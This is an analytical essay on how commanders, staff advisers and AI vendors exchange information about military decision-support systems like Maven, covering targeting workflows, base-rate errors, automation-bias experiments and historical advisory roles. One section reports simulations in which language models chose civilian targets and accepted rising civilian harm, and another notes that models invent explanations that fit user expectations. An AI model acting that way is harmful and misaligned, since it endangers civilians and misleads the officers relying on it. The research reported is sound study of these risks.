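# Communication between commanders, technical advisers and technology companies over military AI decision support

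## What decision-support systems do and who has to talk to whom

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse information or recommend actions for people who make military decisions. It does not itself apply force. Armed forces use such systems to search drone video for vehicles, rank possible targets, match a target with an aircraft and a munition, and plan supplies. Technology companies supply much of the software and the AI models inside it. As a result, commanders know what they want the output for but seldom know how the system fails, and the engineers who know something about its failures know very little about how it is used.

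The two sides can narrow that gap through technical advisers on a commander's staff, company engineers who work beside units, contract terms, test results, incident reports and standing committees. Each is a channel, meaning a recognised route for two parties to exchange information that can change how a system is used.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees written by hand. A simple system might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, an example that Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) give in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. It gives the same answer every time, and an officer can check the calculation by hand. Machine learning replaced many of the hand-written rules with patterns learned from large amounts of data. Nobody can check the resulting calculations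 by hand, so the officer depends on someone else to explain when to trust the answer.

Nadibaidze and colleagues adopt the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system may describe what is there, predict what will happen or prescribe an action, but a person has to act on its output. The distinction is less sharp than these definitions suggest, because forces will probably use the two kinds of system together, and a person's presence in the process does not guarantee that the person exercises much judgement.

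### One target, from detection to strike

Military staffs use the term "targeting cycle" for the sequence of finding and checking a possible target, approving a strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. The policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, works through an invented example. Public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, the main AI platform for intelligence and targeting at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), show what the screens look like.

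An intelligence analyst starts by asking the system for targets in an area. The system combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts from civilians who noticed unusual military movement. In Maven, a computer-vision model that recognises objects in images puts a yellow box around a possible target on live video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. A few mouse clicks then turn the detection into an item in a workflow, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed in a March 2026 demonstration covered by the trade news site DefenseScoop in *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

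The analyst is junior, but that check is very important. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate from Merel Ekelhof's research on targeting that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. The check is also the first point where automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can occur. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the risk grows when a system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation and the operation is moving fast.

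Next, a targeting officer works from a ranked list of targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. The officer picks a target and asks for strike options, and the software pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. Maven lets the officer compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Then new intelligence indicates the target is about to move. The officer asks for options that use only forces already in position. The system returns one, with a revised estimate of civilian harm and a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius.

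A military lawyer now advises the commander, who decides whether to let the target escape or accept more risk to civilians. The law of armed conflict imposes three duties on the commander.

- Distinction: the commander may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, or at civilian objects.
- Proportionality: the commander must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
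- Precaution: the commander must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to break either of the other rules.

In this example all three depend on the software, which first labelled the vehicles as military, estimated the expected harm and drew up the list from which the munition was chosen. The duties still belong to the commander. The commander can ask for the harm estimate to be reviewed, but has no reason to do so without knowing that it relies on old data about the buildings.

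If the commander approves, a user can order the strike from the same interface and watch its effects through surveillance feeds.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds Maven, rejects the idea that the AI picks the target and calls targeting a process, as reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply, in effect, that the system has structured the choice before the human gets to it. Both accounts fit the example, because the officer chose the target but did not decide what was on the list or in what order.

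CSIS is more optimistic and argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. It cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. The comparison does not show how often 20 people catch a wrong label.

### Why the US directive on autonomy does not reach these systems

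People usually cite Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), as the US rule on military autonomy. It sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems", including armed platforms that a person operates remotely. Maven holds data, maps and workflows, and a person gives an order before any weapon acts on its recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore read the directive as excluding software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that it leaves human judgement intact, and they want the Pentagon to add rules for it to the directive.

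The directive also excludes cyber capabilities. When the Pentagon updated it, Michael Horowitz, then head of the emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that several other policies already governed cyber systems (DefenseScoop, 2023). A defender of the directive's present scope could similarly argue that other rules cover decision support. The law of attack applies whatever software the staff uses. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg also wrote, in a March 2026 memo obtained by DefenseScoop, that making Maven a formal acquisition programme would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability.

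The remaining gap is mostly the lack of a set occasion for questioning developers. The 2023 update came with a working group to support senior leaders when they review autonomous weapons, so someone has to question the developers during that review. A targeting platform does not trigger it. Changing which systems require review would not be simple either, because definitions are disputed even for weapons. Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

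### The supply chain behind the screen

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone footage that the Pentagon had too few analysts to watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. The project grew into a platform called the Maven Smart System. CSIS reports that by 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data.

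Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Iran war, in which Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, drove much of the recent growth. Every combatant command (a regional or functional headquarters) was already using Maven by March, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that its uses have widened to include logistics, readiness and budgeting. The number of people who need somebody to explain the system's weak points therefore doubled in about eight months, and many of them do not work on targeting.

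Each of those screens relies on a chain of organisations, with the model developers furthest from the user. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the Pentagon, was responsible for producing the computer-vision models. The large language models, which let users ask questions in plain English and draft courses of action, come from commercial laboratories. Anthropic's Claude was the first in Maven. The Pentagon replaced it after a dispute over contract limits, and by September 2026 Maven's users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Sankar's list of models for the Pentagon as a whole also includes Google's models and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Anyone can download and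 run an open-weight model, so its developer need not have contact with the user.

Palantir is the integrator, fitting the models into military software and procedures. Maven uses a language model through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. The platform also has tools that let users build their own assistants and functions without writing code, and Sankar says these users choose the model. Headquarters staff therefore now do part of the integrator's job, though they may know nothing about the model except its name.

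Less is public about the cloud host, which runs the computing. Palantir said in a 2024 press release, quoted in DefenseScoop (2026), that the geospatial agency's Maven programme provided the cloud infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies have reportedly worked on the platform. Feinberg's memo gave Michael's directorate the authority, previously held by the geospatial agency, to approve Maven and its commercial cloud for use.

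The military programme office has also moved. Maven started under the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it between the geospatial agency and the Chief Digital and AI Office. In March 2026 Feinberg ordered all oversight of the platform moved to the latter, which became the Super Intelligence Office that autumn. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in late November the Pentagon would not confirm who directs the Maven programme, and that an anonymous source said the colonel in the post had left it. People at either end of the chain would want to know who holds that post before delivering a warning.

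The last party is the headquarters staff. The table shows whom each party normally deals with, judging by publicly available contracts, orders and statements.

| Link | In Maven | Normally speaks with | No publicly described route to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | OpenAI and xAI, among others | Palantir; Pentagon officials, about contracts | Analysts and commanders who act on the output |
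| Integrator | Palantir | Developers, programme office, users | None obviously missing |
| Cloud host | Commercial cloud under Pentagon authority | Palantir; the office that approves the system | Headquarters staff |
| Programme office | Super Intelligence Office | Palantir, other Pentagon offices, commands | None obviously missing |
| Headquarters staff | Combatant commands and service units | Programme office, Palantir, other headquarters | Model developers, cloud host |

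The last column covers only the public record, and classified agreements may contain routes that outsiders cannot see. In that record, the developer, who knows most about how a language model fails, has no evident direct channel to the people who rely on it. If OpenAI discovered that a model misreads a certain kind of document, the warning would reach a targeting officer only if Palantir or the programme office passed it on. An analyst who kept seeing the same error would also depend on Palantir or the programme office to tell OpenAI.

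Outsiders get less information about these systems. When DefenseScoop asked about Maven in the spring of 2026, Palantir and several commands referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security.

### Two meanings of "civil-military"

"Civil-military" can describe two relationships, and Maven involves both. One is between the armed forces and civilian companies, for instance between a staff officer and a Palantir engineer. The other, which is what political scientists usually mean, is between the armed forces and the civilians who govern them, namely the president, Congress and the officials the president appoints to run the Pentagon.

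Feinberg and Michael are appointed civilian officials. Feinberg decided which office would run Maven, and Michael gave an account of the switch away from Anthropic, which changed the models that officers use. Congress decides on the funding, including a request for $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a companion system. A company that wants to limit what the military does with its product will therefore be arguing with appointed officials. To learn whether the product works, it needs to talk to the officers, and a good relationship with one group doesn't guarantee a hearing from the other.

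### Four questions to ask of any channel

The engineer who wrote the ranking function or a manager who sells licences may speak for the company, and an analyst or a general may speak for the military.

About what? Two people can talk every week about accounts and training without once mentioning false detections.

Knowing about a system's flaw helps a buyer before the purchase and a commander before the strike. Afterwards, it mainly helps investigators and whoever plans the next operation.

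The listener may have the power to change how the system is used, by withdrawing a model, altering a setting or delaying a strike, or may only be able to take note.

A recent US Marine Corps order answers some of these questions better than others. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Corps gave units at every level access to Maven from October 2026, and told commands to name an implementation lead and find that person's counterparts above and below. The senior commands also report their lead to the Corps's own Maven teams. This answers the first question well, and also the third, since the contact is continuous. The subject of that contact is "coordination and support", which may or may not include errors. On power, the published instructions cover getting people onto the system but don't mention authority to restrict it or take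 them off. By contrast, the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic concerned permitted uses, came to a head well after the model was in service, and ended with the model's removal from Maven.

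## What commanders and engineers need to tell each other

The Marine Corps order does not settle what commanders and engineers should tell each other. They first need to establish which kind of AI they are discussing. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and one platform may contain several kinds. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges data from satellites, radar and other sensors, uses vision models to track objects and language software to read text, and sends alerts according to rules that users write. If an alert fails, the cause may be a badly written rule or a vision model that mistakes a shed for a truck. Different people fix those problems, so an analyst who hears only that "the AI is unreliable" can't do much about it.

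### What the engineers know

Machine-learning systems tend to fail in settings that differ from the data they learned from. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model that learned from pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Users cannot always see that the results are getting worse, so engineers need to tell a headquarters which terrain, sensors and weather their tests covered.

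For each kind of scene it expects, the headquarters needs to know how often the system misses real targets and how often it flags harmless objects. An average error rate isn't enough, because a detector might do very well in open desert and badly under trees, and its average would then depend on how many desert pictures the testers happened to use.

The age of the data matters more in war than in most settings, because the enemy is trying to make it out of date. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which draws on a study of military decision support that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel and on the organisation's own observations, warns that deceptive and unpredictable behaviour by enemy forces can quickly make training data obsolete. A detector trained on last year's images of missile launchers may miss one under a new kind of netting.

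Analysts who use a detector for months learn where it goes wrong, but an update may make that knowledge useless, even if the new version is better on average. Engineers should tell them which kinds of scene the new version handles better and which it handles worse. Replacing one language model with another, as the Pentagon did in Maven in 2026, raises the same problem on a larger scale.

Confidence scores are easy to misread. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and recommends long-range artillery. A commander could reasonably take this to mean that 85 of every 100 such vehicles are tanks. That reading is justified only if someone has checked past scores against what the vehicles really were, in similar conditions. Otherwise the score may reflect little more than how closely the object resembles the tanks in the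 training data.

Users can ask a language model to explain its answer, but Probasco and colleagues warn that these models make up justifications, which tend to match what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer. They cite research in which unfaithful explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

Engineers can't tell commanders everything about a system, because they don't know everything about it themselves. As the ICRC points out, machine-learning systems can fail in ways that no test anticipates. An enemy can also trick a model without the operator noticing. A useful account of a system should include the conditions in which its makers never tested it.

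### What the headquarters knows

Many engineers will never see the place where a unit uses their software. Staff officers can tell them that a valley is under snow, or that the enemy has started moving ammunition in civilian lorries. They can also explain what is wrong with the data. Probasco and colleagues note that units with poor communications may report their own positions inaccurately, and that one busy sensor can flood the system with data from a single area, leading both people and software to rely too much on that data.

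Sometimes the software cannot get the data it needs. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examined how AI could help resupply artillery units with ammunition and plan air sorties. In both cases, the main obstacle was getting access to data rather than writing the software. Individual units keep much of the information in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets of their own design, and only the people who fill in those spreadsheets know what a blank cell means.

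Engineers also have to choose the threshold at which a detector flags a vehicle as military. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more military vehicles but also wrongly flags more civilian ones. The right threshold depends on how the flags are used. If a flag only sends a drone for a second look, a false one wastes a few minutes, but if it puts a vehicle on a strike list, a false one could kill the people inside. The rules of engagement, the orders setting out when and against whom troops may use force, also affect how much evidence a unit needs before it acts. Unless commanders explain how flags will be used and what the rules require, engineers have to guess where to set the threshold.

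People may also use a system in ways its makers did not plan for. Probasco and colleagues describe a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. A senior commander using the same tool may lack the background to notice what it left out or made up. Chatbots make this more likely because they seem able to do anything, so users try them on tasks that nobody has tested. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues more generally that armed forces should judge how well people and machines work together, not just how reliable the model is. Engineers can't judge this without hearing how people use the system.

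For reasons of secrecy, a headquarters won't share its assessment of the enemy with every supplier, but it may not need to. The number an engineer most needs may be the share of vehicles that will be military, and telling them to expect one in twenty reveals much less than the intelligence behind the estimate.

### CSET's advice to commanders

Probasco and colleagues wrote their report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as a simple guide for commanders deciding whether to use a system. They tell commanders to ask about the system's scope, its data and how people interact with it.

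Scope means what the system is for and where it works. A tool that finds sniper blind spots in an image has a narrow scope, and a commander can easily tell when it applies. Predictions about people deserve more suspicion than predictions based on physical laws. Forecasters understand the physics of weather and measure it constantly, yet they can reliably predict it only about a week ahead, and nobody can directly observe what an enemy intends. Some uncertainty will remain however good the software is, just as thousands of tosses can show that a coin is fair but not how it will land next time.

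The commander should ask whether the training data support the system's conclusions, how often the data are updated and what might be unusual about them. A model that predicts uprisings, for example, has at most a few hundred past cases to learn from. Questions about interaction cover the user's biases and false expectations of language models, as well as organisations that cut staff or rush decisions because the software looks fast.

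The report then makes five recommendations.

- Set conditions for use. The commander decides when, where and for what purpose a unit may use the system, and can withdraw it when circumstances change. The precedent is the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that can fire automatically but that crews put into that mode only under strict conditions.
- Train operators and qualify them. Those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination suited to their role.
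- Keep certifying the unit as well as the individual. It should log how it uses the system and share performance data with data scientists, testers and operations analysts.
- Appoint a Responsible AI officer in the unit, similar to a weapons-safety officer, to pass on new information and report incidents.
- Record failures and harms in a central repository that developers, analysts and other users can learn from, and publish at least some of the reports.

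Most of this is sensible, and a commander who can withdraw a system can act on a warning. But commanders can't answer some of the questions on their own. The developer knows what was in the training data, and Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that military decision-makers may not have access to the details of a system or may not understand them. All five recommendations assign work to the armed forces, and none requires a company to answer a commander's questions or announce an update.

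### An invented example: one detector, two places

In an invented example, a company tells a headquarters that its detector finds 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 10 per cent of civilian ones. A unit uses it first on a border road, where 20 per cent of the vehicles are military, and then in a market town, where 5 per cent are. The detector examines 1,000 vehicles in each place.

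| | Border road | Market town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military vehicles | 200 | 50 |
| Civilian vehicles | 800 | 950 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Total flags | 260 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 32% |

If *m* is the share of vehicles that are military, the share of flags that are right is

0.9*m* ÷ (0.9*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*)).

The fraction is the number of correct flags divided by the total number of flags. As *m* falls, there are fewer military vehicles to find and more civilian ones to mistake for them. When one vehicle in ten is military, half of the flags are wrong.

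The detector is as good in the town as it was on the road. If the company tested it again on the same kinds of vehicle, it would get the same 90 per cent and 10 per cent and report no fault. The company can't foresee the drop because it doesn't know that the unit has moved or what the traffic is like. The headquarters knows that the town is full of civilian vehicles, but if the company has told it only "90 per cent", it may well expect nine flags in ten to be right wherever the unit goes. It also needs the false-alarm rate, and someone has to work out what share of the flags will be right in the town.

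Experience makes the problem worse, because analysts who spent a month on the border road learned that about seven flags in ten were right, and they expect the same in the town. A confidence score might not alert them either. Suppose the engineers adjusted the score so that flags marked "69 per cent" were right 69 per cent of the time on the border road. If the software computes the score from the picture alone, a similar picture of a similar truck in the town will still get 69 per cent.

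With these numbers, both sides can discuss what to do. For 69 per cent of flags in the town to be correct, as on the border road, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. They could do this by raising the detector's threshold, but it would then probably miss more military vehicles. Alternatively, the commander could require a second source before anyone treats a flagged vehicle as a possible target. That might be wise on the border road too, where 80 of the 260 flags are wrong.

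Logs would help the engineers notice the change after the move. With these error rates, the detector raises 260 flags per 1,000 vehicles on the road and 140 in the town, so an engineer who sees the count fall can work out that the share of military vehicles has dropped to 5 per cent. This calculation is valid only if the error rates have stayed the same. If the town's delivery trucks look like army trucks, the false-alarm rate will rise too, and the engineer will need the analysts' record of which flags they rejected.

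### How language models behaved in simulated crises

Two error rates can describe a vehicle detector reasonably well, but a language model that suggests courses of action is harder to summarise because military planning seldom has one right answer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) argues that the usual benchmarks, which test factual recall, reasoning or coding, therefore reveal little about how a model would behave in a headquarters.

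Drinkall had language models choose actions for nations over many turns in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, all in their ordinary commercial or public versions. Drinkall counted how often they selected civilian or dual-use targets and scored the simulated civilian casualties they would accept.

All three models selected civilian objects as targets, which the principle of distinction forbids. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and a casualty score of 28.4, while Gemini averaged 0.90 strikes and a score of 17.6. The models also became more tolerant of harm as a crisis went on, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

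These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to models in use now. Drinkall does not claim to predict how a version adapted for military use would behave, and the models chose actions themselves, with no officer deciding whether to take their advice. The differences between models are still worth knowing. LLaMA chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini in the same kind of simulation, and Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. Headquarters staff who build their own tools in Palantir's platform can choose a model from a list of names.

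A developer who tests a model with only one question would miss the rise over time. The headquarters therefore needs to tell the developer how long its planning sessions last and whether staff start afresh or keep adding to the same conversation.

Staff officers from Northern Command also tried out language models for planning in an experiment at the US Army War College. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the models lacked reliable calculation, real geospatial reasoning and reliable memory beyond the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. An integrator could get around some of this by connecting the model to a calculator and mapping software. A planner would then need to know whether a travel time came from the mapping software or was the model's guess. Findings like these go out of date quickly, so anyone passing them on should include the model's version and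 the date of the test.

### Whether knowing the limits changes what people do

This information is useful only if it changes how people treat the system's output. They can make mistakes by accepting bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report an early large experiment on this question in national security. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, participants had ten rounds of either seven or ten seconds each. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an adviser, and could then change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested for the task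 or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If that pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory briefing could make some officers trust AI more without making them better at judging it. But the researchers only measured what people already knew and didn't teach them anything, so the experiment can't show that a briefing would have this effect.

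Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of decisions and the comparison group in an estimated 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

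The cadets also responded to what the researchers told them about testing. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The matched members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). This is the closest the experiment comes to telling people about a system's limits, and it suggests that future officers do listen. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. A misleading description would presumably have influenced the cadets just as much.

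Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were already much better at the task, averaging 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, but not for every other difference between people who go to West Point and people who don't.

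Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and the public did so in 45.1 per cent. The researchers take these similar rates as evidence that training against over-reliance does not cure aversion. I am wary of the size of those figures.

The analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it probably counts rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues note that they can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in a first answer.

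Aversion to automated advice can be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By one account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Evidence from serving officers is scarcer than evidence from cadets, who are still students. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology used in a large war against a major power, and was asked how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the civilian casualties it caused, so that the effect of each on trust could be estimated separately.

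On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest casualty level. The officers' trust therefore depended on how the technology performed. However, they knew from the survey how many civilians the technology had killed, which a commander can only estimate before a strike.

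An officer who cares about accuracy can still ask for the wrong number. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems without a human to hold accountable. In the invented market town, if a detector correctly classified 95 per cent of military vehicles and 95 per cent of civilian ones, half of the vehicles it flagged as military would still be civilian.

Researchers have begun to do more realistic work, and built a detailed replica of a military targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes findings that appear to come from the same study. Participants tended to be averse to the system's recommendations, especially when collateral damage was high. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully.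 This seems to conflict with the research on language models' made-up justifications, but both findings can hold if what matters is whether the explanation is true and whether the user can check it.

### From a survey to a headquarters

Survey experiments can show that a particular piece of information changes people's answers, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a headquarters will make mistakes.

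One reason is that about half of the adviser's recommendations in the aircraft task were incorrect, and a real staff would soon stop using software that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. Officers who would have done well in the survey may therefore accept the errors of a good detector that rarely fails.

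The task also measured only one kind of over-reliance, following wrong advice. It couldn't measure what happens when the system gives no alert and nobody looks. On the invented border road, the detector misses 20 military vehicles, and analysts who look only at flags will never see them.

The officers Lushenko surveyed reported how much they would trust a hypothetical technology. They had no immediate decision to make, no colleagues to argue with and no superior waiting for an answer, and Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Kahn and colleagues add that procedures could instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case even an officer whose own trust is well calibrated might go along with it.

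These differences don't all have the same effect. A lawyer or a second analyst may catch an error that a person working alone would miss, while people who are tired or following orders may let more errors through. Armed forces could test this in their own exercises by giving two shifts the same video with known errors in it, telling only one shift which scenes the detector handles badly, and counting how many false flags each shift passes up to the commander.

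## Advisers inside the headquarters

A technical adviser is a person on or attached to a commander's staff who explains how far the staff can rely on a system. For example, an adviser could calculate that a detector which did well on a border road will be wrong about most of its flags in a market town. Few targeting officers will work that out during a shift. The job is fairly new, but armed forces have put outside experts beside commanders before. A treaty gives lawyers a place in the headquarters, and British scientists gained one during the Second World War.

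### The lawyer in the targeting cell

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to make legal advisers available "when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level". Their advice covers how to apply the Conventions and what to teach troops about them. The 1949 Conventions contained no such rule. Canadian experts introduced it during preparatory talks between 1971 and 1973 (Draper, 2010, *Role of legal advisers in armed forces*). According to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, the duty is now customary law and applies in both civil and international wars. The United States objects to many parts of the Protocol but accepts this one.

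The wording leaves each state to decide many of the details. Some states appoint lawyers at nearly every level of command, while others appoint them only at higher headquarters or when needed. The lawyer may answer only to the local commander or also take direction from the defence ministry's legal department.

In US and allied headquarters, a military lawyer usually works in the targeting cell, alongside the intelligence analysts and the officers who match weapons to targets. For a planned strike, the lawyer reads the target file before it reaches the commander and asks what makes the target a military objective, how old the intelligence is and what assumptions underlie the estimate of civilian harm. When a target appears suddenly, the lawyer asks the same questions aloud in the operations room.

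A military lawyer cannot forbid a strike, because the commander keeps both the decision and the responsibility for it. Commanders listen partly because they may face prosecution for ordering an unlawful attack, and good advice offers some protection. The lawyer can also point to rules that predate the disagreement. Where the ministry's lawyers share supervision of the military lawyer, the commander doesn't have sole control over that lawyer's career. Because legal review is routine, people can ask for an opinion without admitting doubts.

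However, the quality of the file limits the review. In the market town, a lawyer could ask how old the building data are, but would have no reason to suspect that two in three flags are wrong.

### The scientists at Coastal Command

In March 1941 RAF Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines from the air, appointed the physicist Patrick Blackett as personal scientific adviser to its commander-in-chief. Blackett soon set up an operational research section there, a small group of scientists who studied past operations to improve the next ones. The Air Ministry's official history of these sections, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), reprints a 1941 note in which Blackett argued for them.

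Part of the case for having advisers inside the headquarters was secrecy. Signals, track charts and combat reports could not leave the command, so the laboratories that designed the equipment could not analyse its performance. Somebody had to do that work in or near the operations room. Blackett also thought that officers lacked training in probability and that the ablest were too busy for detailed analysis.

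The note gives an example. A laboratory calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more effective than weapon B, but operations produce two successes with A and four with B. To judge whether the laboratory was wrong, Blackett recommended the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly *x* successes when the average is *m*:

*e*⁻ᵐ*m*ˣ ÷ *x*!

If crews used the two weapons equally often and the laboratory was right, A should account for 60 per cent of the successes on average. With only six successes in all, A would still account for two or fewer about 18 per cent of the time, so the results from operations prove very little. A headquarters that counts a handful of mistakes after a software update has the same problem.

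Blackett wanted the section to explain operations to the laboratories and technology to the staff. New devices reached the squadrons almost untested, so he thought their first months in service should count as an extension of their trials. In September 1941 he told the Admiralty, in *Scientists at the Operational Level* (Blackett, 1941), that numerical thinking could help "avoid running the war by gusts of emotion". The talk led to his appointment as chief adviser on operational research in December.

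One of the section's best results concerned depth charges, bombs that explode underwater. E. J. Williams, another physicist, analysed air attacks on U-boats up to August 1941. Crews had definitely sunk the submarine in about 1 per cent of attacks and probably in another 2.5 per cent. They usually set their charges to explode after one second or at a depth of 100 to 150 feet. The deep settings suited a boat that had dived, but in about 40 per cent of attacks the boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. The position of a boat that had been down for longer quickly became uncertain, and Williams estimated that a boat on or near the surface was about ten times as important a target. A 250-pound charge was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet did little harm to a boat on the surface.

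The obvious remedy was a shallower setting, but the firing mechanisms of the time did not work at depths of less than 100 feet. One that worked at 25 feet arrived only in July 1942. Meanwhile the scientists pressed for a more powerful explosive. The chance of catching a submarine within the lethal distance rises with the cube of that distance, so increasing the distance by 20 per cent would raise the kill rate by roughly three-quarters. Charges with a better explosive came into use in April 1942. By 1944 about 40 per cent of attacks on a visible U-boat were lethal, compared with 2 or 3 per cent in 1941. These figures don't separate the effects of the shallower setting, the better explosive and better aiming. The section claimed a share of the credit, along with the naval officers on the staff.

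Another group had made Williams's main point in a December 1939 paper, and the air staff already knew that surfaced boats were the best targets, but the settings had stayed deep. The section supplied figures and staff who were there every day to press for a change.

The head of a scientific section normally ranked with a wing commander, below the heads of the staff branches, but could go directly to the commander-in-chief. The scientists advised and left the decisions to the staff. Both the decisions and the advice suffered when the scientists were away from the staff. At a meeting without them, Coastal Command decided to go ahead with a 600-pound bomb to replace the depth charge, a decision that the official history judges to have been almost certainly a mistake. When Fighter Command's section briefly moved away from headquarters in 1943, its work soon fell below standard.

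Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett complained that the scientists tended to have preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them. The sections also had to resist becoming a "sales agency" for devices from the government's radar laboratory.

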